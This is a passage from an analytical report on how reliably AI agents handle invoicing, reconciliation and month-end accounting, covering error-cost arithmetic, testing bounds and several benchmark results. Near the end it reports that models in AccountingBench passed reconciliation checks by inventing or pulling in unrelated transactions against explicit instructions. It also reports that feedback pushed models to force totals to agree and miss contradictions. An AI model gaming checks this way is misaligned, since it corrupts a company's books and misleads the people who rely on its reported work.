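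Billing needs a success rate much higher than 80%, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can safely run alone for 12 hours. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and it would treat 1,000 invoices the same way. The month-end close is more like one long task, because each step depends on earlier ones.

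The time horizon estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of growth hardly changed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that agents do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with the 26.7 hours that Naam, not METR, extrapolates from benchmark scores. Research at an AI company is a poor stand-in for accounting, but METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and real accounts are often messy.

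### When a check costs more than it saves

Whether 98% or 99.9% is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Suppose, for illustration, that having a person check an invoice costs $4 and an uncaught error costs $200 on average. If the agent has an error rate of p, leaving an invoice unchecked costs $200p on average. Checking it costs $4, provided the check catches every error. The two costs are equal when p = 4/200, or 2%.

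On 1,000 invoices, an agent with a 1% error rate would cause $2,000 of losses, while checking every invoice would cost $4,000, so the company would be better off not checking them. At a 3% error rate, the losses would be $6,000 and checking would be worth the cost.

But reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the break-even rate rises to 4/(200d), or 4% when they catch half. This higher rate doesn't mean the agent is safer. At a 4% error rate, an unchecked invoice costs an average of $8 in errors, while a checked one costs $4 for the check and $4 for the errors reviewers miss. Dropping the check would therefore save nothing, and the company needs a better check or a better agent.

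Rare, large losses lower the break-even rate. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose one error in 200 sends $50,000 to the wrong bank account and the others still cost $200 each. The average loss per error is $449, and the break-even rate falls from 2% to 0.9%.

The company might not discover this in a trial. At a 1% error rate, the $50,000 loss would occur about once in 20,000 invoices, so a trial of 3,000 invoices would have an 86% chance of missing it. In that case, the company would go on believing that errors cost $200.

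Averages also don't show whether a company can survive its worst loss. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. It makes more sense to base the rule on what an error could cost, including any legal penalty. With a 1% error rate, a $4 check is worthwhile wherever an error would cost more than $400. A company can use the same calculation to decide which payments need a person's approval.

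### How much testing a low error rate requires

If an agent processes n invoices in a trial without error, its true error rate could still be above zero. For an error rate p, the chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)ⁿ if the invoices are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the bound is about 3/n.

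A company can support a claim that its agent's error rate is under 2% if the agent processes about 150 invoices without an error, but a claim of under 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the agent makes one error, the company needs about 4,700 invoices in total to support the 0.1% claim.

Invoices from the same supplier are not independent. They share a layout, tax treatment and payment terms, so an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the next correctly, and a misunderstanding will recur every month. Suppose a trial uses 100 invoices from each of 30 suppliers. In the extreme case, where the agent gets each supplier either always right or always wrong, the trial contains only 30 independent cases. A trial with no errors would then put an upper bound of only about 10% on the error rate.

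In most trials, results on invoices from the same supplier are partly correlated. The standard correction for grouped data in survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With 100 invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 invoices provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the bound on the error rate is about 1.1%. Running the agent ten times on each of 300 invoices has the same weakness. It measures consistency well, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle invoices it has never seen.

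The answers used for grading must also be more accurate than the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. An automated grader also makes mistakes. Benchek and colleagues compared their grader with the majority verdict of three experts. It passed 28 of the 867 criteria that the experts judged unmet and failed 21 of the 820 that they judged met.

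That is good enough for ranking models, but a grader with the same false alarm rate would flag about 26 of every 1,000 correct invoices. If the agent makes one error in a thousand, people would have to check all the flagged invoices to find it.

An agent that makes no errors in a trial may still make them under other conditions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because databases and software interfaces change and an agent can get worse without anyone noticing.

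### Acting only when confident

An agent may be reliable enough to handle some of a company's invoices unchecked, even if it isn't reliable enough for all of them. In selective automation, the agent acts alone when its confidence is high and passes everything else to a person. For example, an agent that makes 40 errors in 1,000 invoices has an error rate of 4%. That is twice the break-even rate, so the company shouldn't leave all of its work unchecked. But if 32 of the errors fall among the 200 invoices on which the agent is least confident, the company can check only those, because the error rate on the other 800 is 1%.

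| What a person checks | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 invoices | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| None | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| The 200 with the lowest confidence | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| 200 chosen at random | $800 | $6,400 | $7,200 |

Checking only some invoices saves money if the agent's confidence helps predict which ones it got wrong. Otherwise, the company might as well pick invoices to check at random, which costs much more than checking them all.

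An agent is well calibrated if it's right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. Calibration matters when the company uses reported confidence to decide which invoices to check. If checking an invoice costs $4 and an error costs $200, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 98%. If it reports 99% but is right only 95% of the time, the company loses an average of $10 per invoice to save $4.

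The other property is discrimination, meaning the agent reports higher confidence when it's right than when it's wrong. An agent that reports 96% for every invoice, and is right 96% of the time, has perfect calibration but gives the company no way to choose which invoices to check. Poor discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration. A company can correct calibration from its own records, by treating "99%" as 95% if the agent is right on 95% of the invoices with that score, but no such adjustment can separate the agent's correct invoices from its mistakes when they all have the same score.

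Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench result is mildly encouraging for invoice processing, which is more like τ-bench, with its fixed rules and database records, than GAIA.

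However, an agent's confidence doesn't account for information it missed. An agent that skips the search for messages about an order may be very confident in a bill with the wrong price.

A company can look for signs of error that don't rely on the agent's assessment of its own work, for example by running it on the same invoice more than once in a test copy of the accounts. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, agents were right 90.2% of the time when their sequence of tools was consistent from run to run, and 61.2% when it wasn't. The company could send an invoice to a person whenever the sequences differ. This would miss the mistakes that an agent makes every time, which were common in Artificial Analysis' office tests. A person therefore still has to check a random sample of the invoices that the agent handles alone, because the company can't otherwise tell whether those 800 invoices contain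 8 errors or 32.

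## How well do agents do accounting work now?

As of late 2026, the best models get about nine in ten short bookkeeping tasks right. On month-end work that depends on a company's files, they usually get part of the answer right but seldom all of it. These results come from two benchmarks built on invented companies, so a business can't use them to predict the error rate on its own invoices.

### Short tasks

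DualEntry released version 1.0 of its benchmark in October 2026, with 101 invented cases in eight areas. In a typical accounts payable case, the model has to record a $2,400 bill from CityPrint for marketing brochures, dated March 10 and due April 10. It looks up the supplier and the right account in a test company and saves a draft bill, which a program compares with a reference answer. In 44 cases, the program checks the fields of a structured answer like the draft bill. In the other 57, the model gives a number, names an account or treatment, or picks from a list.

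Each model attempts every case three times, each time starting from a freshly restored company, and passes the case if it succeeds in at least two runs. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon tie for first, each passing 92 of the 101 cases (91.1%). Argon is the most consistent of the leading models, passing 86.1% of cases in all three runs. Grok 4.7 passes 88.1% of cases, but only 74.3% in all three runs.

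Scores vary much more within single areas. Models pass between 66.7% and 100% of the bank reconciliation cases and between 33.3% and 91.7% of the accounts receivable cases. Each of these areas has only 12 cases, so one case changes a score by more than 8 points. Argon passes 11 receivable cases but only nine reconciliations, while Kimi K3.1 Pro passes nine receivable cases and all 12 reconciliations. A model that passes all 12 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%, by the same reasoning as for a trial without errors.

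A run can also pass with errors in the record. Outside the multiple-choice cases, a run passes with a score of 0.8 out of 1. If the program gave five fields equal weight, for example, a bill with one wrong field would pass. Some numerical answers can be off by 0.5% and still be accepted, which would be about $24 on the $4,750 bill for the short delivery. DualEntry warns that a pass doesn't prove every detail was right. The share of completely correct answers could therefore be lower than 91.1%.

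The models in the test work with DualEntry's own accounting software, so the company benefits if they do well, but it has no obvious stake in which model does best. The grading uses fixed checks, which leave the company little room to favor a model. The choice of cases matters more, because the company decided how hard they would be.

The cases may also be so easy that they don't separate strong models from cheap ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passes 84.2% of them at $0.003 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 passes 85.1% at $1.18, about 400 times the cost. Claude Fable 5.2 shares first place in Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*, which combines several more general tests, but passes only 81.2% of DualEntry's cases.

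### Month-end work in a company's files

APEX-Accounting, which Benchek and colleagues published in July 2026, is much closer to a bookkeeper's daily work. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote 160 tasks about ten invented companies, each partway through closing its books for a month. The agent gets a short request with no list of files, and has to find and read 7.5 files on average to answer it.

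The law firm in the public sample, for example, has 90 files, including 21 invoices from contract lawyers, two sets of monthly bank statements, a year of time entries and a spreadsheet of the general ledger. The experts also planted contradictions between files, which an accountant is supposed to notice, and kept a register of them.

Each task has about 14 pass-or-fail criteria. Benchek and colleagues ran each of nine models eight times on every task. The table shows the five highest-scoring models and the lowest-scoring one.

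| Model | Criteria met | Fully right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight (pass@8) | Right all eight times (pass^8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

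GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% amounts to about four tasks. No model fully solved 93 of the 160 tasks, or 58%, in any run.

Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, conclude from the first column that the best models complete just over half of the work a professional would. That is too generous, because a reconciliation with only half of the right findings still leaves the accounts wrong, and someone has to redo much of the work to learn which findings to trust. The second column is a better guide to what a company would get from an agent that posts its first answer.

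The first two columns also show that the agents' successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Fable 5 met all 14 criteria in nearly one attempt in ten. If it had met each criterion independently 56.4% of the time, it would have met all 14 in only about one attempt in 3,000. But it was inconsistent even on the easier tasks. It succeeded on every attempt for only about a tenth of the tasks it solved at least once.

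The results by type of task, again as the share of criteria met, don't show billing to be much easier than reconciliation:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciliation | 61 | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Data entry | 26 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Explaining variances | 28 | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% |

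Data entry here means posting or updating journal entries, suppliers' bills and customer invoices. These tasks required eight files on average, so typing was a small part of the work compared with working out what to post. Schedules and accruals, such as spreading a prepaid cost over a year or estimating a bill that hasn't arrived, were the hardest tasks for almost every model.

An invoice is routine when the order, the delivery and the price match, or when someone has already decided what to do if they don't.

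### What a larger budget buys

Benchek and colleagues also tested five of the models with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with $1, about 42% with $5 and 55.2% with $50. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with $1 and only 4.7 percentage points more with $50.

Most of this difference comes from the price of tokens. A dollar bought about 71,000 tokens from Claude Fable 5 and 645,000 from Muse Spark 1.1. Because the whole record of the task counts against the budget at every step, 71,000 tokens let Claude Fable 5 do little more than begin, and it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks.

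Beyond a certain point, spending more improved scores very little. On the $50 budget, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, but their scores were within four points of each other. In a separate comparison, three models did slightly worse with unlimited tokens than with a cap of 5 million. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer instead of exploring past its best candidate.

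With the same budget, agents tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, probably because harder tasks take more tokens and still end in more mistakes. A company could try treating high token use as a warning sign and have a person check any invoice on which the agent used far more than usual, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Were the tasks unusually hard?

APEX's tasks are harder than a random sample of month-end work, because Benchek and colleagues selected them for difficulty. Their experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, but models did so well on these that their scores barely differed. The researchers therefore averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each company's 16 hardest tasks, and built the benchmark from the ten companies with the lowest averages.

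The test was made from models' failures, which may have lowered all the scores. Benchek and colleagues reply that the filter didn't determine the ranking. They used models from three developers, and two successors of those models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still came first and third. This is a fair defense of the ranking, but it doesn't address whether the filter lowered the scores overall. The 56.4% score therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the quality of work a company would get on an ordinary month-end close.

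The public sample shows how much the choice of company can affect scores. Its tasks come from the easiest of the 11 companies that passed the filter, and Claude Fable 5 met 67.9% of the criteria on them, 11.5 points more than on the main test. However, Muse Spark 1.1 did no better on the sample than on the main test, and the sample has only ten tasks.

But selection can't explain all of the failures. Claude Fable 5 solved 9.5% of the 160 tasks in the benchmark. Even if it would have solved all 439 candidate tasks outside the benchmark, completely and on the first attempt, it would have solved about 76% of the whole pool. That would leave errors in about one task in four, far above the 2% break-even rate in the invoice example. The 76% is an upper limit, because a model can score well on a task without meeting every criterion. Mistakes in the answer key don't seem to explain the failures either.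 When independent experts redid 20 of the tasks from scratch, they disagreed with the key on only 3 of 276 criteria.

It is harder to tell whether real companies' books contain as many contradictions as these experts planted. Mercor and Ramp, the companies behind the benchmark, also have a financial interest in the result, because both have more to sell if the models still fall short by themselves.

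### Scores since July

By late September, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the top score to 61.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Claude Fable 5.1 followed at 61.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. Claude Fable 5 still scored 56.4%, which suggests the tasks hadn't changed. The rise of about five points in two months therefore probably reflects better models.

In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reported a top score of 71.5%, but on a revised test with 100 tasks instead of 160 and scores averaged over four runs instead of three. The grader now also penalizes agents for hedging across several answers.

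These changes make it impossible to tell how much of the latest increase is progress. When Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents, a related benchmark for other professions, its experts audited the tasks three times to check that each had a single correct answer and that the files contained enough information to reach it. If the accounting tasks went through the same process, agents would score higher without being better at accounting, but the penalty for hedging would push scores down.

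Mercor reports that the best models on the revised test meet most of the criteria but still complete only a small share of the tasks on the first attempt.

### Why the two benchmarks differ so much

DualEntry tasks include the facts the agent needs, while APEX tasks require the agent to find them. The short delivery of 95 units could appear in either test. A DualEntry-style request would be to record a bill from this supplier for 95 units at $50, and the agent would only need to choose the right accounts and multiply correctly. An APEX-style request would be to process the month's supplier invoices, and the agent would have to discover that five units were missing, that the price was $2 too high and that the company has a policy for such cases.

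The scoring widens the gap because a model can pass one of DualEntry's cases by scoring 0.8 in two of three runs, while a full solution in APEX has to meet every criterion.

The two tests also rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 led APEX in September, but 15 models score higher than it on DualEntry's benchmark. It passes 94.6% of the easy cases there but only 64.3% of the hard ones, while Gemini 4 Carbon passes 89.3% of the hard ones. A company that chooses a model based on a test of short cases might get one that handles the month-end close poorly.

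Searching through files may not be the main difficulty, though. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on simplified versions of four APEX tasks. These were shorter and better defined, but the model still had to find the right numbers in a company's working files. It scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. On the full benchmark, it had met 54.5% of the criteria.

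Twenty attempts at four tasks are a small sample, and Barton's tasks may have been easier in several ways. But the gap is so wide that how the task is defined probably matters a great deal. Agents seem able to find a fact when they know which one they need, but they do much worse when they also have to work out which facts matter and which rule applies.

A company can supply some of that definition itself by writing down what an agent should do about a short delivery, a price difference or an unexplained deduction. The instructions would have to be brief, because even the best model struggled with the 100-page handbook in Surge AI's test.

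### Comparisons with human accountants

Barton gave the same four tasks to 12 licensed accountants, who worked without AI. Barton calls them junior accountants, although they had about five and a half years of experience on average. Their average score was about 37%, and the best of them reached about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. At the median US accountant's wage, their work cost $10.35 for each criterion met, compared with $0.21 for Claude Opus 5.

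The low human score has a lot to do with the tasks, which were designed to defeat AI models. Their hidden requirements built on one another, so an accountant who overlooked one number could lose most of the marks. The expected scores were about 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company before, whereas a company's own bookkeeper would know, for example, which supplier always ships late.

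The accountants' average of 37% is also somewhat at odds with the check on the full benchmark, in which independent experts agreed with the answer key almost completely. Those experts may have had more experience or more time. Either way, an average of 37% in these conditions doesn't mean that accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong.

Barton's study supports the narrower conclusion that a current model can beat accountants at detailed, well-specified work that they have to do alone. It didn't test whether the model would call a customer about a missing $100 when it should.

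Digits, which sells accounting software, makes a similar claim about simpler work in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. It tested general AI models, outsourced accountants and its own product on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Each had to assign every transaction to an account, and a panel of professional accountants supplied the correct answers. Five general models beat the outsourced accountants. The best of these models was right 81% of the time, or 87% with extra tools and context, and Digits' product was right 97.8% of the time.

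Digits can use both results to sell its product. It can tell firms that pay outsourced accountants that AI can do this work better, and tell firms considering a general model that Digits is 17 points ahead of the best one. That lead may also depend partly on access to information. Two businesses can record the same purchase in different accounts, and a company's past entries usually show which one it uses. Digits stresses that its product works inside the ledger, where it can see those entries, and general models also improved when they got more context.

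Assigning transactions to accounts is also only one step in bookkeeping, which includes reconciling accounts, writing to suppliers and deciding whether to pay them. Three models got all 13 of DualEntry's classification cases right, but a case like a $450 payment to Staples is easy, and a real bank feed contains many harder ones.

For a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, the number of errors it makes matters more than whether it beats human accountants. Five models beat the outsourced accountants, and the best of them got 81% of the transactions right, so the accountants must have been wrong on more than 19%, which is a low standard to beat. The best general model would still put 380 of the 2,000 transactions in the wrong account, or about 260 with extra tools and context. Digits' own product would get 44 wrong, and someone would still have to find them.

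## Why do agents fail at reconciliation?

The best agents usually find the documents they need for a reconciliation, then draw a wrong conclusion from them. These mistakes are hard to catch because the two records may still agree afterwards, and nothing in the agent's report shows that anything is missing.

### What went wrong in 74 runs

To find out why agents did so poorly on the APEX-Accounting tasks, Benchek and colleagues worked with accounting experts to list 39 types of failure in seven categories. The experts read low-scoring runs and checked the grading by hand to make sure the model had made a mistake. The researchers then sampled 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and had a language model assign each run to one type.

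| Failure | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong inference from documents | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Wrong way of filtering or combining data | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 |
| Dropped or contradicted its own correct result | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Misapplied an if-then rule | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Failed to connect several sources | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **All reasoning errors** | **19** | **21** | **13** | **53** |
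| Missed information | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Didn't follow instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Poor planning or self-correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Reasoning errors account for 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 79% of Claude Fable 5's. The experts' list of failure types also includes incorrect tool use and faulty calculation, but none of the 74 runs fell under either. The models could operate the software and do the sums, so a better connector or calculator would not have prevented these failures.

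In a typical failure, the agent had the right documents and often the right intermediate figures, but applied the wrong basis to them. In one task, an organization held $15,000 that it could release only with the donor's written authorization. Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's written report as that authorization and released the money, but a program director can't give permission on a donor's behalf.

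In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of room-nights, but it first subtracted the rooms that were out of order. In a hypothetical example, a cost of $90,000 spread over 3,000 room-nights is $30 per night. Subtracting 150 nights for rooms under repair changes the result to $31.58, which looks just as plausible. Leaving out unusable rooms might be correct at another company, so a reviewer who doesn't know this company's rule would probably accept the figure.

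Agents also reach correct results and then fail to keep them. Muse Spark 1.1 computed a correct allocation in one task, then rescaled the weights and got a different answer. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that a model can identify a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. In the short-delivery example, an agent with this problem would read 95 units on the receiving record and still post a bill for 100.

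Such a mistake may not show in the wording of an answer. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office tasks, describes a run in which Claude Code, using the model Kimi K3, had to check the contracts of three employees involved in a fraud investigation and file an alert listing those whose contracts expired before December 31, 2025. The agent left out an employee whose contract expired on October 29, 2025, because it treated that date as later than December 31. Someone would have to check the contract dates again to find the mistake.

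The percentages for each model are rough. With only 22 to 28 runs per model, the difference between 79% and 59% could be chance. Each run also has only one label, although one mistake often leads to another. The sample contains only low-scoring runs, so the mix of errors might differ in runs that missed just one or two criteria.

Having a second model check the first would miss some reasoning errors, because two models can make the same mistake. Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the square footage of one new lease as the total for the whole company. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both took a wrong cost variance from the same source and posted it.

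But the models often fail on different tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 16 tasks at least once that Muse Spark 1.1 never solved, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 that Claude Fable 5 never did. So there is good reason to involve a person when two models disagree, but only weak evidence that both are right when they agree.

### Two balances that agree at zero

Accountants often treat agreement between two records as a sign that both are correct. Muse Spark 1.1 did the same at the law firm and missed $23,500 of misrecorded fees.

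Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and recover them later, for example from a settlement. Until then the client owes the firm the money, so the firm records the cost as an asset, in an account for client cost advances. In the task, hard costs belong in that account, and soft costs are expenses. Hard costs are generally payments to outsiders for a particular case, such as an expert's fee, and soft costs are the firm's own, such as photocopying.

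The agent had to compare the firm's separate list of advances with its general ledger at the end of December, and check that each cost was in the right place. It reported that both records showed a balance of $0.00. Three other comparisons also agreed: $29,400.00 with the trust account, $47,587.09 with the firm's practice-management software and $45,000.00 with a settlement. The agent proposed only one correction, relabeling three transactions totaling $2,950 from soft to hard costs on the firm's list, which would not change the ledger.

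The correction it missed would move the $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees from expenses to the advances account:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client cost advances | $23,500 | |
| Contract attorney fees | | $23,500 |

Without this entry, the firm's assets and its profit before tax are both $23,500 too low.

The balances agreed because the fees were missing from both records. Suppose the correct balance is T, and the two records are off by a and b. The comparison then gives

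```text
(T + a) − (T + b) = a − b
```

which is zero whenever the two errors are equal. A reconciliation can therefore reveal an error only if it affects the two records differently.

For this reason, a comparison is more convincing when different people keep the two records. A bank keeps its own account of a company's cash, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the company's bookkeeper. The firm's list of advances and its ledger are much less independent, since both depend on how someone at the firm classified each bill. If that person misclassified the lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, the fees would be missing from both.

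To find this kind of error, an accountant has to start from the documents instead of the balances, and check whether each contract lawyer's invoice went to the right account under the firm's rules. Muse Spark 1.1 came close to this. Partway through the run, it wrote a code comment about whether other clients' cases had bills that were recorded as expenses but belonged in the advances account, and then searched for them. But it never checked whether the $23,500 it had already found was in the right account.

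Benchek and colleagues class the agent's failure to open the firm's addendum on these fees as the main error, and its inference from the zero balance as secondary. Even without the addendum, the agent had reason to question why the advances account was empty, because it knew the firm had paid outside lawyers to work on a client's case.

The run met 11 of the task's 24 criteria, so an agent can earn almost half the marks for a reconciliation while missing the error the task was built around.

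### Correct entries and a wrong balance sheet

An agent can also record the right entries but report the wrong totals, or get the amounts right but attach them to the wrong documents. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately, using 710 sets of documents from invented businesses in eight industries. The easiest sets have about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest have about 25 to 35, some of them irrelevant.

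A model receives the text of the documents, the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to return the journal entries, the documents that support each entry, and a balance sheet, which shows what the business owns and owes at the end of the period. In 230 of the sets, the documents contradict each other, and the model should name the contradiction and record nothing.

One of the hardest sets includes a purchase from a supplier who bills in British pounds. The model needs four documents to record it:

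| Document | Information |
| --- | --- |
| Supplier's invoice | £37,480.16 |
| Exchange-rate notice | $1.3234 per pound, which makes $49,601.24 |
| Payment advice | $51,422.78, at $1.3720 per pound |
| Bank statement | $51,422.78 left the account |

When the invoice arrives, the company should record $49,601.24 of stock and a debt of the same amount. When it pays, it clears the debt and records the extra $1,821.54 as a currency loss. If a model also used the payment-date exchange rate for the invoice, it would record $51,422.78 of stock and no loss. Its entries would balance and its cash would match the bank statement, but the stock would be overvalued. Foreign currency was the hardest subject in the test. In the sets that involved it, no model's entries led to the correct balance sheet more than 8% of the time.

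Tumpati and colleagues scored each balance sheet in two ways. They compared the balance sheet the model produced with the correct one, to the cent. They also ran the model's entries through a ledger program and checked the resulting balance sheet. The scores below are for the 480 sets without contradictions.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet from its entries correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
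| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of the sets, but the model itself reported the correct one in only 6.7%. This gap matters less for an agent that works in accounting software, because the software calculates the balance sheet from the ledger. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide for a company, and its best score is only 54.8%.

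A small gap between a model's two scores can be partly a result of incomplete work. Grok-4.3's scores are close partly because it submitted only 40% as many entries as it should have. Its balance sheets matched its entries more often than other models' did, but both were incomplete.

The models also had trouble linking entries to documents. On a smaller, 143-set version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were correct. Stronger instructions to cite evidence lowered this error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so the model's main difficulty was choosing among documents that looked relevant.

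Some of these citation errors may be minor. The list of documents has to match the answer key exactly, so an entry that cites the payment advice but leaves out the invoice counts as wrong. Two finance professionals who reviewed the answer key gave its citations the same rating in only 18 of the 25 sets they both examined, though neither rejected any.

If an agent records a customer's $6,000 payment against the wrong invoice, the total owed is still correct, but the customer may get a reminder for a bill it has already paid.

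Long documents contributed to the failures, but the difficulty of the accounting had a larger effect. When the researchers added 30 irrelevant documents to sets that contained only relevant ones, the share of correct balance sheets calculated from Gemini 3 Flash's entries fell by about 18 percentage points. The same model reported the correct balance sheet in 95% of the easiest sets and 2% of the hardest.

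Most of these models were well below the best available when the results appeared in June 2026. GPT-5 dated from August 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort, and the other five ran with reasoning turned off. Today's leading models would probably score much higher, especially if they could use accounting software. The test's more useful finding is that a model can get any one of the entries, evidence and totals right and the others wrong, so a company should check each separately.

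### When feedback makes detection worse

One way to help an agent is to tell it when its figures don't agree. Tumpati and colleagues tried this with a program that calculated a balance sheet from the model's entries, compared it with the one the model had reported, and sent back the differences. For example, the program might list current assets as $48,500 in the model's report but $51,300 according to its entries. The program didn't reveal the correct answer, and the model had one chance to revise.

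Feedback raised the share of correct reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. It also worked much better than trying again. In 45 sets, Gemini 3 Flash had recorded the right entries but reported the wrong balance sheet. One round of feedback corrected 84% of these, while picking the best of three new answers corrected 29%.

However, the same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they identified correctly fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment had only 23 contradictory sets, so these drops amount to about three, four and twelve sets, and Gemini 3 Flash's could be due to chance. After a second round of feedback, its drop grew to 21.7 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

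Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the feedback steers the model toward the wrong problem. If the model misses a contradiction at first, the program reports only that its totals disagree. The model then tries to make them agree instead of checking whether the documents can be reconciled at all. Companies that build such a check should have the agent look for contradictions first and let it stop with a difference unresolved.

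Without feedback, the six models noticed a problem in 80% of their attempts at the contradictory sets and named the right contradiction in 72%. They were best at spotting a bank statement whose closing balance didn't follow from its transactions (98%) and worst at spotting a tax claim that the documents didn't support (23%). They identified an invoice whose lines and tax didn't add up to its total only 60% of the time, although a fixed rule could catch that error every time.

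### Errors that carry over from month to month

Each task in these tests starts from records the researchers prepared, but an agent that keeps a company's books starts each month from its own earlier work, including its mistakes. The startup Penrose tested this in July 2025 with AccountingBench, in which models closed a year of books, month by month, for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose judged the results against a human accountant's books.

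Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before working out what the source data meant, then had difficulty correcting the results.

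Some of the errors involved when to record income and costs. Lee reports in *AI In Accounting* that the models had trouble with accruals, depreciation and deferred revenue, which is money a customer has paid for a service the company hasn't delivered yet. The models tended to use cash accounting instead, which records income when the money arrives.

Suppose, for illustration, that a software company sells one $12,000 annual subscription on the first of every month. It earns $1,000 a month from each, and owes the customer the rest of the service. An agent that treats every payment as revenue would produce these errors:

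| By the end of | Cash received | Revenue actually earned | Revenue overstated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | $12,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| March | $36,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| June | $72,000 | $21,000 | $51,000 |
| December | $144,000 | $78,000 | $66,000 |

The cash account would agree with the bank every month, so a bank reconciliation would never reveal the problem.

The models in AccountingBench kept passing its reconciliation checks as their books got worse. According to a passage from Penrose quoted on Hacker News, a model could pass a check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones" until the numbers added up. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. The models could also write their own tools in Python, so difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain it. Human bookkeepers sometimes do the same thing, and accountants call such an entry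 a plug.

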